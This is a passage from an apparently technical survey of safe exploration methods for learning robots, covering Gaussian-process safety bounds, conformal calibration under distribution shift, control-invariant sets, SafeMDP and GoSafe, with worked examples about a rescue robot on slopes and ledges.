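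The real robot then tries policies from the collection. The real safety score of every policy is predicted by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The predictions start at the simulated scores, and each real trial corrects them, most strongly for policies with similar outcomes. For example, if the simulator predicted that the puck would stay 16 cm from the edge but the real distance was 12 cm, the model lowers its predictions for nearby targets by almost 4 cm. If the puck has to stay at least 10 cm from the edge, a nearby policy with a simulated distance of 13 cm is no longer acceptable.

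The robot may try a policy only if it passes this test:

```
μ − κ·σ ≥ λ
```

Here μ is the predicted safety score, σ its uncertainty and λ the safety limit. A larger κ requires a wider margin. Among the policies that pass, the method chooses the one with the greatest expected improvement in reward, using a second Gaussian process to predict rewards.

If the model's predictions and uncertainties are accurate, κ also limits the chance of breaking the safety limit. With κ at 2, the chance is at most 2.3% per trial. That adds up to as much as 34% over 15 trials, so a robot that can't survive a single failure needs a larger κ. With κ at 3, the chance over 15 trials is at most about 2%.

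Kaushik and colleagues tested the method with a real Kuka arm, a floorball stick and an ice hockey puck on a whiteboard. They repeated the experiment eight times, with 15 trials each time, and compared the full method with three alternatives.

| Method | Average violations in 15 trials | Best reward before a violation (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| SafeAPT without real corrections to safety | 4.4 | 0.89 |
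| SafeAPT with only one simulated condition | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| Direct search over policy parameters | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The second row is the most relevant to the Prague method. That version used the worst simulated safety score without correcting it, much as the 2016 method relied on its simulator, and the puck broke the limit in about 29% of trials. Wider simulator ranges and larger margins might have lowered that rate, but the result shows that an uncorrected worst-case score can fail often. SafeAPT had no violations in 120 trials, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 2.5% at 95% confidence.

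In simulation, the method occasionally violated safety limits. An arm that had to stay at least 1 unit from four unsafe regions came closer in about 5 of 300 trials, and a hockey task had one violation in 300. A spacecraft that had to stay above a safe altitude had no violations.

A puck too close to the edge damages nothing, but a rescue robot might not get a second trial. SafeAPT has no real data before the first trial, so the safety of that trial depends entirely on the simulated scores and the margin. Later trials are better protected. The approach could suit the pallet task if the measured impact served as the safety score, but it would be much harder to apply to rubble, where the robot doesn't face the same problem 15 times in a row.

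### Updating an unknown value during a run

A robot can also learn about its surroundings during a run. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020), Shih, Meier and Rai proposed a method for robots whose equations of motion are known except for one value, such as the mass of an object in the gripper. The robot keeps a best estimate of this value and a range that should contain the true one.

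Before each action, the method simulates a safety policy, trained in advance to avoid obstacles, for many values in the range. It keeps the result that comes closest to danger. If that result leaves enough margin, the robot may take any action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. After the action, the method compares the predicted movement with the real one and updates the range.

This is the worst-case rule of the cautious simulator, except that the set of possible values, Θ, changes as the robot moves. Shih and colleagues prove that the calculated safety value is never too optimistic if Θ is a finite list that includes the true value. The proof works because the trained safety policy can't do better than the best possible policy, and the worst result over the list can't be better than the result for the true value. In practice, the unknown value usually lies in a continuous range,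 so the method tests only a sample of values and the proof no longer applies. The margin also has to cover whatever harm one arbitrary action can do before the next check.

A test with a simulated car shows why the updates matter. The car's real speed was 2.0 m/s, but the initial estimate was 1.8 m/s, with a range from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s. When the car used only the estimate of 1.8 m/s, it turned too late and hit an obstacle. When it always used the full range, it avoided the obstacle but turned away so early that it missed its goal. With updates, it avoided the obstacle and reached the goal.

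Shih and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials for each case below, starting each trial close to danger. The robot took random or deliberately risky actions whenever the method allowed them. The table gives the percentage of trials without a collision.

| Simulated robot | Small error in the unknown mass: updated / fixed estimate | Larger error: updated / fixed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with two links | 99 / 93 | 99.5 / 85 |
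| Arm with three links | 53 / 35.5 | 39.5 / 27.5 |
| Arm with three links and damped joints | 93.5 / 80.5 | 87 / 64.5 |
| Quadrotor | 93.5 / 89.5 | 95 / 85 |

The difference was small when trials began at random positions, because the robot rarely came near an obstacle. In a separate test, the two-link arm learned to reach a series of goals. It collided in 4 of 100 runs with the safety method and in 21 without it.

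Even with updates, the undamped three-link arm hit the obstacle in about half of the difficult trials. The probable cause is its safety policy, since Shih and colleagues report that damping makes a good policy easier to learn. Knowing the exact mass doesn't help much if the robot can't reliably avoid the obstacle.

All these tests took place in simulation. An object's mass is a convenient unknown because it stays the same while the robot holds it, but the friction under a rescue robot can change within a metre. A narrow friction range learned on dry concrete would be dangerous on a wet patch, so the robot would need to widen the range again whenever the ground might have changed.

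### Learning the model from scratch

More recent work does without a hand-built simulator. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train seven neural networks to predict the result of each action. If the networks' predictions differ for a situation, they probably haven't had enough data about it, so the algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, treats that situation as off limits, along with failures.

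In each round, the algorithm first trains the seven networks on all the data so far. It then uses them as a simulator to train a safety filter, which changes a proposed action as little as possible while keeping the robot away from failures and uncertain situations. Finally, the robot learns its task with the filter on and collects 40,000 new interactions. This data reduces the networks' uncertainty in more situations, so the next filter can allow more actions.

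The filter earns 1 point for each step inside the permitted region and loses 100 for leaving it. It could score well by forbidding almost everything, so the training also penalises restrictiveness. Many simulated runs begin shortly before an earlier failure (10 to 50 steps in one test), when a better action might still have prevented it. Failures increased when Eisele and colleagues removed this selection of starting points. The Prague loop could use the same idea by testing more perturbed states near earlier simulated failures and fewer deep inside the known-safe region.

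In Dyna-SAuR, unlike in the reconstructed Prague loop, real outcomes can move the boundary of the region. On the invented slope, data from clean drives at 25° could lower the networks' uncertainty about 26°, and the region could grow beyond the cautious simulator's limit. But if all the training data come from dry slopes, all seven networks may wrongly predict good grip, with low uncertainty, on a wet slope that looks the same to the sensors.

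Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated robots, a cart that had to reach a goal while balancing a pole and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. They repeated each test ten times. On both robots, Dyna-SAuR had at most a hundredth as many failures as the three methods they compared it with, and on the cart it never had more than one failure in a whole training run. It performed its tasks at least as well as the other methods designed for safety, but a method that ignored safety achieved higher rewards than any of them.

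These counts exclude the initial data, 30,000 interactions for the cart and 4 million for the walker. At ten interactions per second, collecting that data on a real robot would take 50 minutes for the cart and 111 hours for the walker. The walker's region grew less than the cart's, and Eisele and colleagues list expansion in systems with many variables as a limitation.

Collecting the initial data would be a bigger problem for a rescue robot. The data came from a controller that could already keep the cart or walker upright, with noise added to its actions and every second action replaced by a random one. A flipper robot at the top of a staircase could not safely try such actions, so an operator or a conservative simulator would still have to guide its first drives.

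## What the loop does and does not guarantee

The best argument that the loop keeps a robot safe has five premises:

1. The simulator is cautious, so it never labels an unsafe state safe.
2. The robot measures its state correctly.
3. The classifier's false-safe rate is at most α.
4. The states the robot meets resemble the ones used to calibrate the classifier.
5. A safe state always offers an action that leads to another safe state.

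Without the classifier, the robot starts in and enters only states that the simulator has cleared. These states are safe because the simulator is cautious and the measurements are correct. From each one, some action leads to another cleared state, so the robot can keep driving indefinitely without entering an unsafe state. That action must lead to a cleared state, not merely a safe one, because the robot can only choose among states it knows about. The robot will almost never return to exactly the same pitch and terrain height, so the simulator has to check each new state before the robot enters it, or check whole policies, as the Prague group did in 2016.

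With the classifier, the robot may also enter states that the simulator rejected or never checked, and the guarantee is then probabilistic. If the next state comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the chance in a single decision that the state is unsafe and the classifier accepts it is at most α.

### How small risks add up

If each decision has a 1% chance of an unsafe step, 100 independent decisions have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one. To keep the chance of any unsafe step across all 100 decisions at 5%, the chance per decision has to be about 0.05%. To certify an error rate that low with 95% confidence, the classifier must correctly reject about 5,990 unsafe examples without a miss, by the same rule that requires 59 examples for a 5% limit.

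| Decisions | Allowed risk per decision | Unsafe examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 5,990 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | about 59,900 |

Real decisions aren't independent. A controller that chose flipper angles ten times a second would make 300 decisions in a 30-second pallet crossing, but neighbouring ones would be nearly identical. For 100 decisions with a 1% risk each, the total risk could range from 1%, if a single shared mistake accounted for all of it, to 100%, if the mistakes never coincided. Since nobody knows where a particular robot falls in this range, the safe assumption is that the risks add up, which still gives 5% for 100 decisions at 0.05% each.

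### When the simulator or the sensors are wrong

To explore safely, a robot needs some assumption like that of a cautious simulator. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* argues that safe exploration is almost impossible without a model of the environment, because the robot could discover dangerous actions only by taking them. The paper assumes a model that predicts a set of possible next states, which always includes the true one. If every state in the set is safe, the actual next state is safe too.

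Neither clean real runs nor a limited sample of friction values can prove this premise. Simulator errors also tend to occur together, because many safe labels depend on the same assumptions. A 1% chance that those assumptions are wrong for a particular building is therefore a 1% risk for the whole mission. If they are wrong, however, the robot may encounter false safe labels everywhere.

The premise about measurement is never exactly true. The simulator's worst-case label already allows for sensor errors, but the SVM scores only the measured state. Suppose the SVM accepts slopes up to 28° and the pitch reading can be off by 2°. A slope that measures 27° could then be 29°, so the robot should attempt only slopes that measure 26° or less.

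A state can also leave out variables that affect safety. The pallet task's two variables can have the same values whether the robot is creeping forward or sliding, so a single label can't be right for both unless the simulator uses the worse case. The 2016 experiment avoided this problem because it labelled whole rollouts from a fixed starting position. A loop that labels states would need to include speed, flipper angles and probably other variables, which would require many more simulations.

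### What a 2% false-safe rate means at the frontier

The limit α is hard enough to establish, since simulator labels that are partly wrong weaken it to α/(1 − π), where π is the share of rejected states that are really safe. But even a correct α limits only the share of unsafe states that the classifier accepts, whereas the robot needs the chance that an accepted state is unsafe:

```
chance = u·r / (u·r + (1 − u)·g)
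```

Here u is the fraction of frontier states, those just outside the current region, that are unsafe. The classifier accepts a fraction r of the unsafe frontier states and a fraction g of the safe ones. Suppose u is 50%, r is 2% and g is 40%. Out of 1,000 frontier states, the classifier accepts 10 of the 500 unsafe ones and 200 of the 500 safe ones, so about 4.8% of the accepted states are unsafe.

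| Unsafe share of the frontier | Unsafe states accepted, per 1,000 | Safe states accepted, per 1,000 | Chance that an accepted state is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 360 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 18 | 40 | 31% |

The risk increases as the known-safe region grows. Once the region covers most of the true safe set, few safe states remain to be found, so a growing share of the newly added states are unsafe, even if the classifier's false-safe rate stays at 2%.

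These figures are based on the robot picking an accepted state at random, but a learner picks the states with the highest expected reward. If the ten wrongly accepted states include a dangerous drop that is also the fastest way down, the learner may choose it every time and break the robot, even though the false-safe rate is still 2%.

High rewards often lie close to danger. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) includes a simulated task in which a robot has to swing a rod as far as possible without reaching 90°, so the best policy works right next to the limit.

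### How exploration undermines calibration

A calibration set describes the states that one policy visits. The loop uses the calibration result to choose a new policy, which visits different states. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift and measured its effect on robot navigation. Their robot uses a vision model that draws boxes around chairs, and it plans a path between the boxes. Some boxes are too small, so the method enlarges them by a calibrated amount. But larger boxes change the robot's path, so the robot sees the chairs from different angles, at which the vision model may be less accurate.

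Dixit and colleagues compared two calibration methods in 100 simulated rooms. One limited the average error over rooms and viewing positions, and it missed chairs more often than allowed at every error limit they tried. Their own method stayed within the limit. It used the worst error over a fixed sample of positions in each room, so the robot's path no longer mattered.

A system that stays safe in every calibration run can fail in every run after its policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a system whose single variable, x, must not fall below zero. The model has the effect of the controls backwards, so a command it predicts will raise x lowers it. The calibration policy always gives the opposite command, which makes x rise in every run and keeps the system safe. These runs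 yield a bound on the model's error that holds 90% of the time. The new controller uses this bound as a safety margin and pushes harder in the direction the model predicts is safe, so x falls below zero in every run.

The problem would probably be milder for the flipper robot. Early on, most of the unsafe states near its path are obvious, such as deep holes beside a flat floor. Later, as the robot moves on to steeper ground, more of them are borderline. Suppose the SVM rejects all the obvious cases but accepts 20% of the borderline ones. If 10% of the held-out unsafe examples are borderline, the measured false-safe rate is 2%. When exploration raises that share to 50%, the rate rises to 10%, even though the SVM hasn't changed.

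*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a general bound on this loss, for danger regions learned from human feedback. It uses the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. With N calibration examples, the allowed error ε grows to:

```
ε + N/(N + 1) · (2d − d²)
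```

With ε at 2% and N at 100, a distance d of 0.01 doubles the bound to about 4%, and a distance of 0.1 raises it to about 21%. In the example with borderline states, d is 0.4 and the bound is about 65%, far above the actual rate of 10%. The bound is therefore pessimistic, but the bigger problem is that nobody can measure d for ground the robot hasn't reached.

Statisticians have studied the same circular dependence in other settings. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) deals with models whose training data determine which molecules to test next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends this to many steps, each of which may depend on all the earlier data, as in the Prague loop. Both papers assume that the relationship between an input and its label stays fixed. This assumption fails for a robot whose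 state doesn't include friction, since the same pitch and height can be safe in a dry room and unsafe in a wet one.

The shift can also affect a fallback policy. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a simulated cart balances a pole while one policy steers it towards a goal and a separate safety policy takes over when the risk rises. In one failed run, the safety policy took over before the mistake but didn't prevent it. The paper's explanation is that the goal-seeking policy moves towards states the safety policy rarely visited in training. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a similar gap in networks that estimate the risk of actions. Such a network may be trained almost entirely on a safety policy's cautious actions, then have to estimate the risk of very different ones during the task, such as dragging a bag along a table.

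### Training on its own answers

The reconstructed loop retrains the SVM on labels from the simulator. Adding the states the SVM accepts to the safe examples would require no simulation, but the SVM would then train on its own mistakes. On the invented slope, suppose the SVM extends the region 3° beyond the steepest safe example. The boundary moves from 25° to 28°, still below the real limit of 30°. If the SVM's acceptance of 28° then overrides the simulator's unsafe label there, the next boundary is at 31° and the one after that is at 34°, with nothing in the training data to correct the error.

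Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse classifiers that retrain on their own labels while the data gradually shift. They construct a worst case in which the loss, a measure of error between 0 and 1, doubles every two shifts. A loss that starts at 0.01 is then at least 0.32 after 12 shifts and 0.5 after 14. Without shift, the loss grows at most linearly, to no more than 0.13 after 12 rounds of retraining.

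Those results use a loss that caps the penalty for any single example. The hinge loss in an ordinary SVM has no cap, and Kumar and colleagues describe a case where a classifier trained with it gets every example wrong after only two shifts. These are worst cases, and the method often helps in practice. On images of handwritten digits that slowly rotated by up to 60°, retraining raised accuracy from 32% to 88%. But a 12% error rate would be far too high for a robot, which can't tell which of its own labels are wrong.

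It would be safer to add a state only after the robot has driven through it undamaged, because the label would then come from a real run rather than from the classifier. A lucky run can still produce a wrong label.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to collect new calibration data after each round. A 2% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 149 unsafe examples, all correctly labelled and from near the latest policy's path. Even then, the data describe the policy that just ran, not the next one.

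Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by adding a margin for how much the next policy could increase the model's error. They tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, using 200 new calibration runs in each of 20 rounds, or 4,000 in total. The error was supposed to stay within its bound in 90% of runs. It did in 67% of runs with a single calibration at the start, 87% with new data in every round but no margin, and 99.8% with both new data and the margin. The robot didn't hit anything with any of the three methods, so losing the guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a crash.

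To calculate the margin, the designer needs limits on how strongly a small change in the state or the controls can affect the robot's motion. The margin given by the standard calculation grows exponentially with the length of the run. It would probably be useless for a robot at the top of a step, where a tiny change decides whether it stays up or falls. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, also requires a first policy that is already safe. It deals with a car whose driving changes how pedestrians behave.

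A team can also keep the new policy close to the old one, though this slows exploration. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses data from a safe policy to set how far an untested one may depart from it at a risk level the user chooses. Its experiments include question answering and biomolecular engineering.

The 2016 policy search has such a limit, on relative entropy, but its purpose is to keep learning stable. In Pecka and colleagues' toy problem, the limit is 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is then at most √(0.1/2), or about 0.22. The chance of an unsafe rollout could therefore rise by up to 22 percentage points in one update, so a limit that keeps learning stable can be much too loose for safety.

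A risk budget divides the total allowed risk among the rounds. Suppose a team plans ten rounds of 100 decisions and accepts a 5% chance of an unsafe step overall, which leaves 0.005% per decision. The team also has to divide the 5% chance that a calibration is wrong among the ten rounds, because it calibrates in each one. Each round then needs about 106,000 new unsafe examples. If the team doesn't know how many rounds there will be, it can halve the allowed risk each round (2.5%, 1.25% and so on), but the number of examples at least doubles with every round.

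Dixit and colleagues' approach suggests calibrating on places instead of states, which would be less demanding. A team would find the SVM's highest score for an unsafe state in each of 59 places, then set the cut-off at the highest of those 59 scores. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of similar places would then contain any unsafe state that the SVM accepts. The risk would no longer add up across states within a place, wherever the policy drives. But someone has to find and correctly label the unsafe states in all 59 places.

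The strongest remedy is to require every new state to pass the simulator check. The guarantee then no longer depends on the classifier or its calibration, and the risks stop adding up as long as the simulator is conservative. However, the robot gives up every state the SVM could have recovered, so on the invented slope it stays below 25° permanently. The robot also has to wait for the simulations. At 50 runs per state and 1.8 seconds per run, checking 300 states takes seven and a half hours on the notebook computer from the track tests. The SVM would still be useful for choosing which states to simulate first, since a mistake there would only waste computing time.

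### Undamaged but already doomed

The true safe set always satisfies the last premise, because if the robot can avoid damage from a state, some action leads to another state from which it can still avoid damage. But a short simulation can miss damage that comes later, as with the gas turbine.

Suppose the robot starts to slide down a wet 20° slope, 2 m uphill from an edge, and the friction coefficient is 0.3. Gravity pulls it down the slope at 3.4 m/s², and friction can counter only 2.8 m/s² of that. Driving the tracks uphill doesn't help, because friction is already at its limit. The robot accelerates at about 0.6 m/s² and goes over the edge after 2.6 seconds. At the start it is undamaged, level from side to side and barely moving, so a one-second simulation would label the state safe.

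Luo and Ma call such states irrecoverable, and Hans and colleagues call them supercritical. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give the example of a fast car on a slippery road that will hit an obstacle even if it brakes as hard as it can. They assume that every irrecoverable state leads to damage within some fixed number of steps. If so, a simulation at least that long will catch them all. But the length needed depends on the surroundings. If the sliding robot starts 10 m from the edge, it falls after 5.8 seconds, so a five-second simulation misses the fall.

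A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the robot in the set. If the set contains no damaged states, the robot can stay undamaged forever by choosing such an action at each step. It therefore only has to look one step ahead instead of running a long simulation.

One way to find the set is to start with all undamaged states, remove those from which every action leads outside the remaining states, and repeat until nothing changes. For example, suppose a robot approaches an edge on a floor divided into cells. Its speed is the number of cells it moves per step, and braking lowers the speed by one before each move. The table shows how many free cells the robot needs ahead of it to stay in the set.

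| Speed | After one round of removal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

After one round, a robot at speed 4 with three free cells still seems safe because it can brake to 3 and stay within the edge for that step, but it goes over on the next. At these speeds, a fourth round removes no states, so the set is control-invariant. With real friction and uneven ground, the action has to keep the robot inside the set under every condition the designers consider possible. With many state variables, there are too many states to check one by one.

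Tan and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate the set. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, each step without damage earns 1 point, and each later point counts 1% less than the one before. A state from which the cart can stay safe forever is worth 100 points, while one that must fail within ten steps is worth at most 9.6. In theory, their cut-off of 50 classifies as irrecoverable every state that must fail within 68 steps.

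The trained networks were less reliable. A basic version met the conditions for a control-invariant set in 48% of sampled states and labelled 77% of states safe. Restricting the network's output to the possible range of values raised the share of states that met the conditions to 75%, but lowered the share labelled safe to 48%. Extra training on known unsafe states further increased the share that met the conditions. These differences didn't show up in ordinary measures of learning, such as total reward.

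Luo and Ma build the idea into a loop that resembles the Prague one. It starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. In each round, the method learns a model of the robot's motion, then a set of states that the current policy never leaves according to that model, and then a better policy that stays inside the set. During exploration, the robot tries varied actions but takes one only if every next state possible under the model is in the set. Otherwise it follows the current safe policy. In simulated tasks with two to four state variables, the method had no safety violations, while the methods they compared it with had at least 80 unsafe runs even on a simple pendulum. Luo and Ma still don't offer a formal guarantee for the whole method, because it relies on neural networks whose worst-case errors are hard to bound.

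The Prague loop does not guarantee that the SVM's region is control-invariant. A state in the region may be safe, but the only safe path from it may pass through states the SVM rejects. The simulator partly solves this because it clears a state by testing a specific controller. If the robot runs out of permitted actions in a cleared state, it can switch to that controller and use it until it comes to rest. A state that only the SVM accepted has no such fallback, because the simulator either never checked it or found that the controller failed there.

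## Methods that prove more, and what they assume

The Prague loop can expand the region only as far as its conservative simulator allows, and its guarantee depends on that simulator, which nobody can fully check. Other methods use the robot's own measurements to extend the region, and prove, either with certainty or with high probability, that it contains no unsafe states. All of them assume some limit on how much nearby states can differ. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* argues that such an assumption is unavoidable. Once the region is as large as the robot's model allows, it can grow only if the model becomes more certain about states outside it. But the robot collects data only inside the region, and without some kind of continuity those data provide no information about the states outside.

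### What one measured margin can clear

Suppose the flipper robot can withstand a deceleration of 20 m/s². It drives off a 5 cm ledge and measures an impact of 8 m/s², which leaves a margin of 12 m/s². If each extra centimetre of height adds at most 2 m/s² to the impact, the robot can safely drive off any ledge up to 6 cm higher. One drive off a 5 cm ledge has therefore cleared every ledge up to 11 cm. The general rule is:

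```
cleared distance = m / L
```

Here m is the measured margin and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most the safety measure can change per unit of distance. This method uses a real run in place of the simulator and the rule in place of the SVM.

Suppose the impact really grows by only 1 m/s² per centimetre, so the true limit is 17 cm. The robot doesn't have this information and uses L = 2.

| Ledge | Measured impact | Margin | Cleared up to |
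|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 8 m/s² | 12 m/s² | 11 cm |
| 11 cm | 14 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 14 cm |
| 14 cm | 17 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 15.5 cm |
| 15.5 cm | 18.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 16.25 cm |

Each drive extends the safe region by half of the remaining distance, so the region approaches 17 cm but never passes it. The proof depends entirely on L. With L = 0.5, ledges up to 29 cm would have counted as safe after the first drive, and the robot would probably have broken on the second.

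This rule needs a safety score that the robot can measure. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, avoid that by assuming smoothness of the robot's movements instead. They count a state as safe if the robot can certainly get from it back to an initial safe set. If the robot takes similar actions in similar states, the results must also be similar:

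```
distance between results ≤ Ls·(distance between states)
                           + La·(distance between actions)
```

For example, suppose a jump of −2 from position 10 landed at position 8, and Ls is 1.4. The same jump from 10.5 must land within 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 of position 8, so between 7.3 and 8.7. If that whole interval is already in the safe region, the robot can add 10.5 to the region without having been there. Every further recorded jump gives another interval, and the landing point must lie where they all overlap, so more data can only narrow the range.

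The guarantee holds with certainty if the two constants are large enough and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Slipping tracks would violate the second condition.

Bıyık and colleagues also wanted to explore with as few actions as possible. Their algorithm picks the action that should remove the most uncertainty per step, counting the steps needed to get into position. They tested it on two simulated robots that jump along a line, one through mud and one over hills. In the mud, random exploration soon left the robot unable to move. On the hills, a version that always chose the largest immediate growth stayed at one edge. It expanded the region to about 6.2 on that side and 1.7 on the other, while the true limit was 6.6 on both. The full algorithm did better, but after 600 actions it had not found the whole safe region either.

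Both robots had a single state variable. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has to explore the region's boundary because it doesn't extrapolate. The number of states on that boundary grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Confidence bounds

A Gaussian process, the kind of model SafeAPT uses for its safety predictions, makes better use of noisy measurements than a single margin does. Its prediction μ and its uncertainty σ, which grows with distance from the measured states, give two bounds:

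```
upper = μ + β·σ
lower = μ − β·σ
```

If the score is the impact, a state passes when its upper bound is at most 20 m/s². Suppose β is 2 and the model predicts 16 m/s² for a 14 cm ledge, with an uncertainty of 3. The upper bound is 22, so the robot isn't allowed to try it. The lower bound is 10, so the ledge could be safe and is worth learning about. The robot instead drives off a 12 cm ledge that has already passed. If the prediction for 14 cm stays at 16 and its uncertainty falls to 1.5, the upper bound drops to 19 and the ledge passes.

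SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adds the condition that the robot must be able to return to the current region. It starts from that region and adds every passing state from which one action leads back into it, then every passing state from which one action leads to those, and so on until there are no more to add. The robot must also be able to reach each new state without going through one that fails.

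The paper proves that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores the entire safely reachable part of the environment, up to a chosen accuracy, without breaking the safety constraint. As measurements accumulate, the bounds tighten, so a safe state next to the known-safe region eventually passes the safety check unless it lies very close to the limit. The Prague loop has no such result. On the invented slope, SafeMDP could keep going past 25° towards 30° if the danger increased smoothly and the robot could always drive back.

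The proof assumes that the set of states is finite, that the safety score is regular enough for the chosen Gaussian process, and that the robot knows in advance where each action leads. The demonstration used digital terrain models, with a rover exploring an unknown map.

### When an action can go wrong

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to robots whose actions have random results with known probabilities, such as a rover that aims for a safe square but may slip into an unsafe one beside it. The method admits a state only if every place where the robot might end up on the way there is acceptable. It also changes the return condition to require that, from each state in the region, some action has a chance of leading back towards the known-safe states and no chance of leaving the region. The robot may need several attempts, but in a finite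 region it gets back with probability 1.

The researchers compared the method with an earlier one that ignores randomness, which they modified so that it could check the next intended state and replan. In the first test, a simulated robot crossed eight maps with hidden dangers, and each action had its intended result only 35% of the time. The second test used continuous positions. In the third, a simulated arm had to push its way past containers of unknown weight without tipping any by more than about 18°.

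| Test | Runs per method | Earlier method: reached goal / became unsafe | Safe Stochastic Explorer: reached goal / became unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80 | 35% / 65% | 100% / 0% |
| Continuous positions | 425 | 42% / 50% | 70% / 7% |
| Pushing containers | 55 | 36% / 51% | 76% / 0% |

The container result comes from the more cautious of two settings. Under the other, 82% of runs reached the goal and about 4% became unsafe.

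The second row shows how much the guarantee can weaken in practice. The continuous version drops the return condition, approximates the distribution of the safety score and keeps β fixed. With this version, the robot became unsafe in 29 of 425 runs. Shinde and colleagues mainly attribute these failures to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings, such as how quickly uncertainty grows with distance. A robot on unfamiliar ground has the same problem because it must choose these settings before it has much data. In another study, they fitted some of the settings to dense samples of the map taken in advance, which a robot exploring an area for the first time wouldn't have.

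Another version gradually lowered β, to as little as 1.45, when no new target was available. This raised the success rate with continuous positions from 70% to 88% and the share of unsafe runs from 7% to 10%. If the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, a state that barely passes with β at 1.45 has about a 7% chance of being unsafe.

The method was also tested on a real Franka arm with a spatula, which had to get past Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rocks and packing foam. The arm reached its goal in both an easy and a hard arrangement and kept the cans within the tipping limit, while an arm that drove straight to the goal knocked them over. These tests show that the method can run on hardware, but two arrangements are too few to establish a failure rate.

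### Reaching a separate safe region

All these methods expand from what the robot already knows. If a strip of unsafe states separates two safe regions, the robot can't take measurements in the strip, so its uncertainty about the far side stays high and the far side never passes the test, even if it is safe. The same happens with policies if, for example, a weak flipper correction and a strong one are both safe but a medium one makes the robot rock until it topples. The Prague group's 2016 search could in principle find both sets of safe policies, because a simulator can test any policy without trying its neighbours first.

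*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) works on the real robot. It extends SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses Gaussian processes to search for better policies near ones already estimated to be safe. SafeOpt runs each chosen policy to the end, whereas GoSafe monitors the robot during the run and can switch to a backup policy, so it can try policies that may be unsafe.

It works in three stages:

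1. It runs ordinary SafeOpt from the usual starting state and improves the policy within the first safe group.
2. It varies the starting state as well, and learns which policies are safe from which states. This gives it a set of states with a known backup.
3. It tries policies from anywhere in the search space. If the robot reaches the edge of the set from stage 2, a backup policy takes over. If a run finishes without help, its policy becomes the start of a new safe group, which stages 1 and 2 then explore.

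A run that the backup interrupts might have ended well, so GoSafe can repeat it when more states have a backup.

GoSafe's backup lets the robot reach a separate group of policies. The robot's path is continuous, so it has to cross the edge of the known safe set before it can fail, and GoSafe switches to the backup there. However, the backup doesn't let the robot reach a physically separate area, such as the far side of a pit.

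Baumann and colleagues prove that a robot using GoSafe breaks no constraint at any time, with a probability the user chooses. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a limit on how complicated the safety function can be, at least one safe starting policy and continuous monitoring. They also prove that GoSafe finds the best policy it can safely reach. This is the best policy overall only if the path of that overall best policy stays inside the largest set of states that the robot can learn to recover from.

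GoSafe tuned two numbers in the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm with a pole that has to stay upright. After 20 runs in stage 1 and 100 in stage 2, it began the wider search, where the backup cut most runs short. It found a second safe group with a slightly better policy, and the pole never fell. A method that tolerates failures found similar policies in only 28 and 18 runs, but with 10 and 7 failures respectively.

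The experiment did not fully meet the conditions of the proof, because it used confidence bounds of a fixed width instead of the width the theorem prescribes. The sensors also took only 50 readings per second, so the controller had to switch to the backup early. On a rescue robot, the backup would be the hardest part. Once the robot has started to tip off a step, no policy may be able to save it, so GoSafe would have to learn where recovery becomes impossible without going past that point.

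### Computing the largest recoverable set

Reachability analysis, which supplied the waypoint labels for the camera-guided robot, computes the whole recoverable set at once, rather than starting with a small region and testing its neighbours. It allows for the worst disturbance within set limits.

Suppose a quadrotor is falling at 3 m/s, and full thrust slows it by 4 m/s² in still air. It needs 3²/(2 × 4), or about 1.1 m, to stop. If gusts can reduce that deceleration by up to 1 m/s², it may need up to 1.5 m. At 1.3 m above the lowest permitted height, it is therefore safe in still air but not in the worst gusts.

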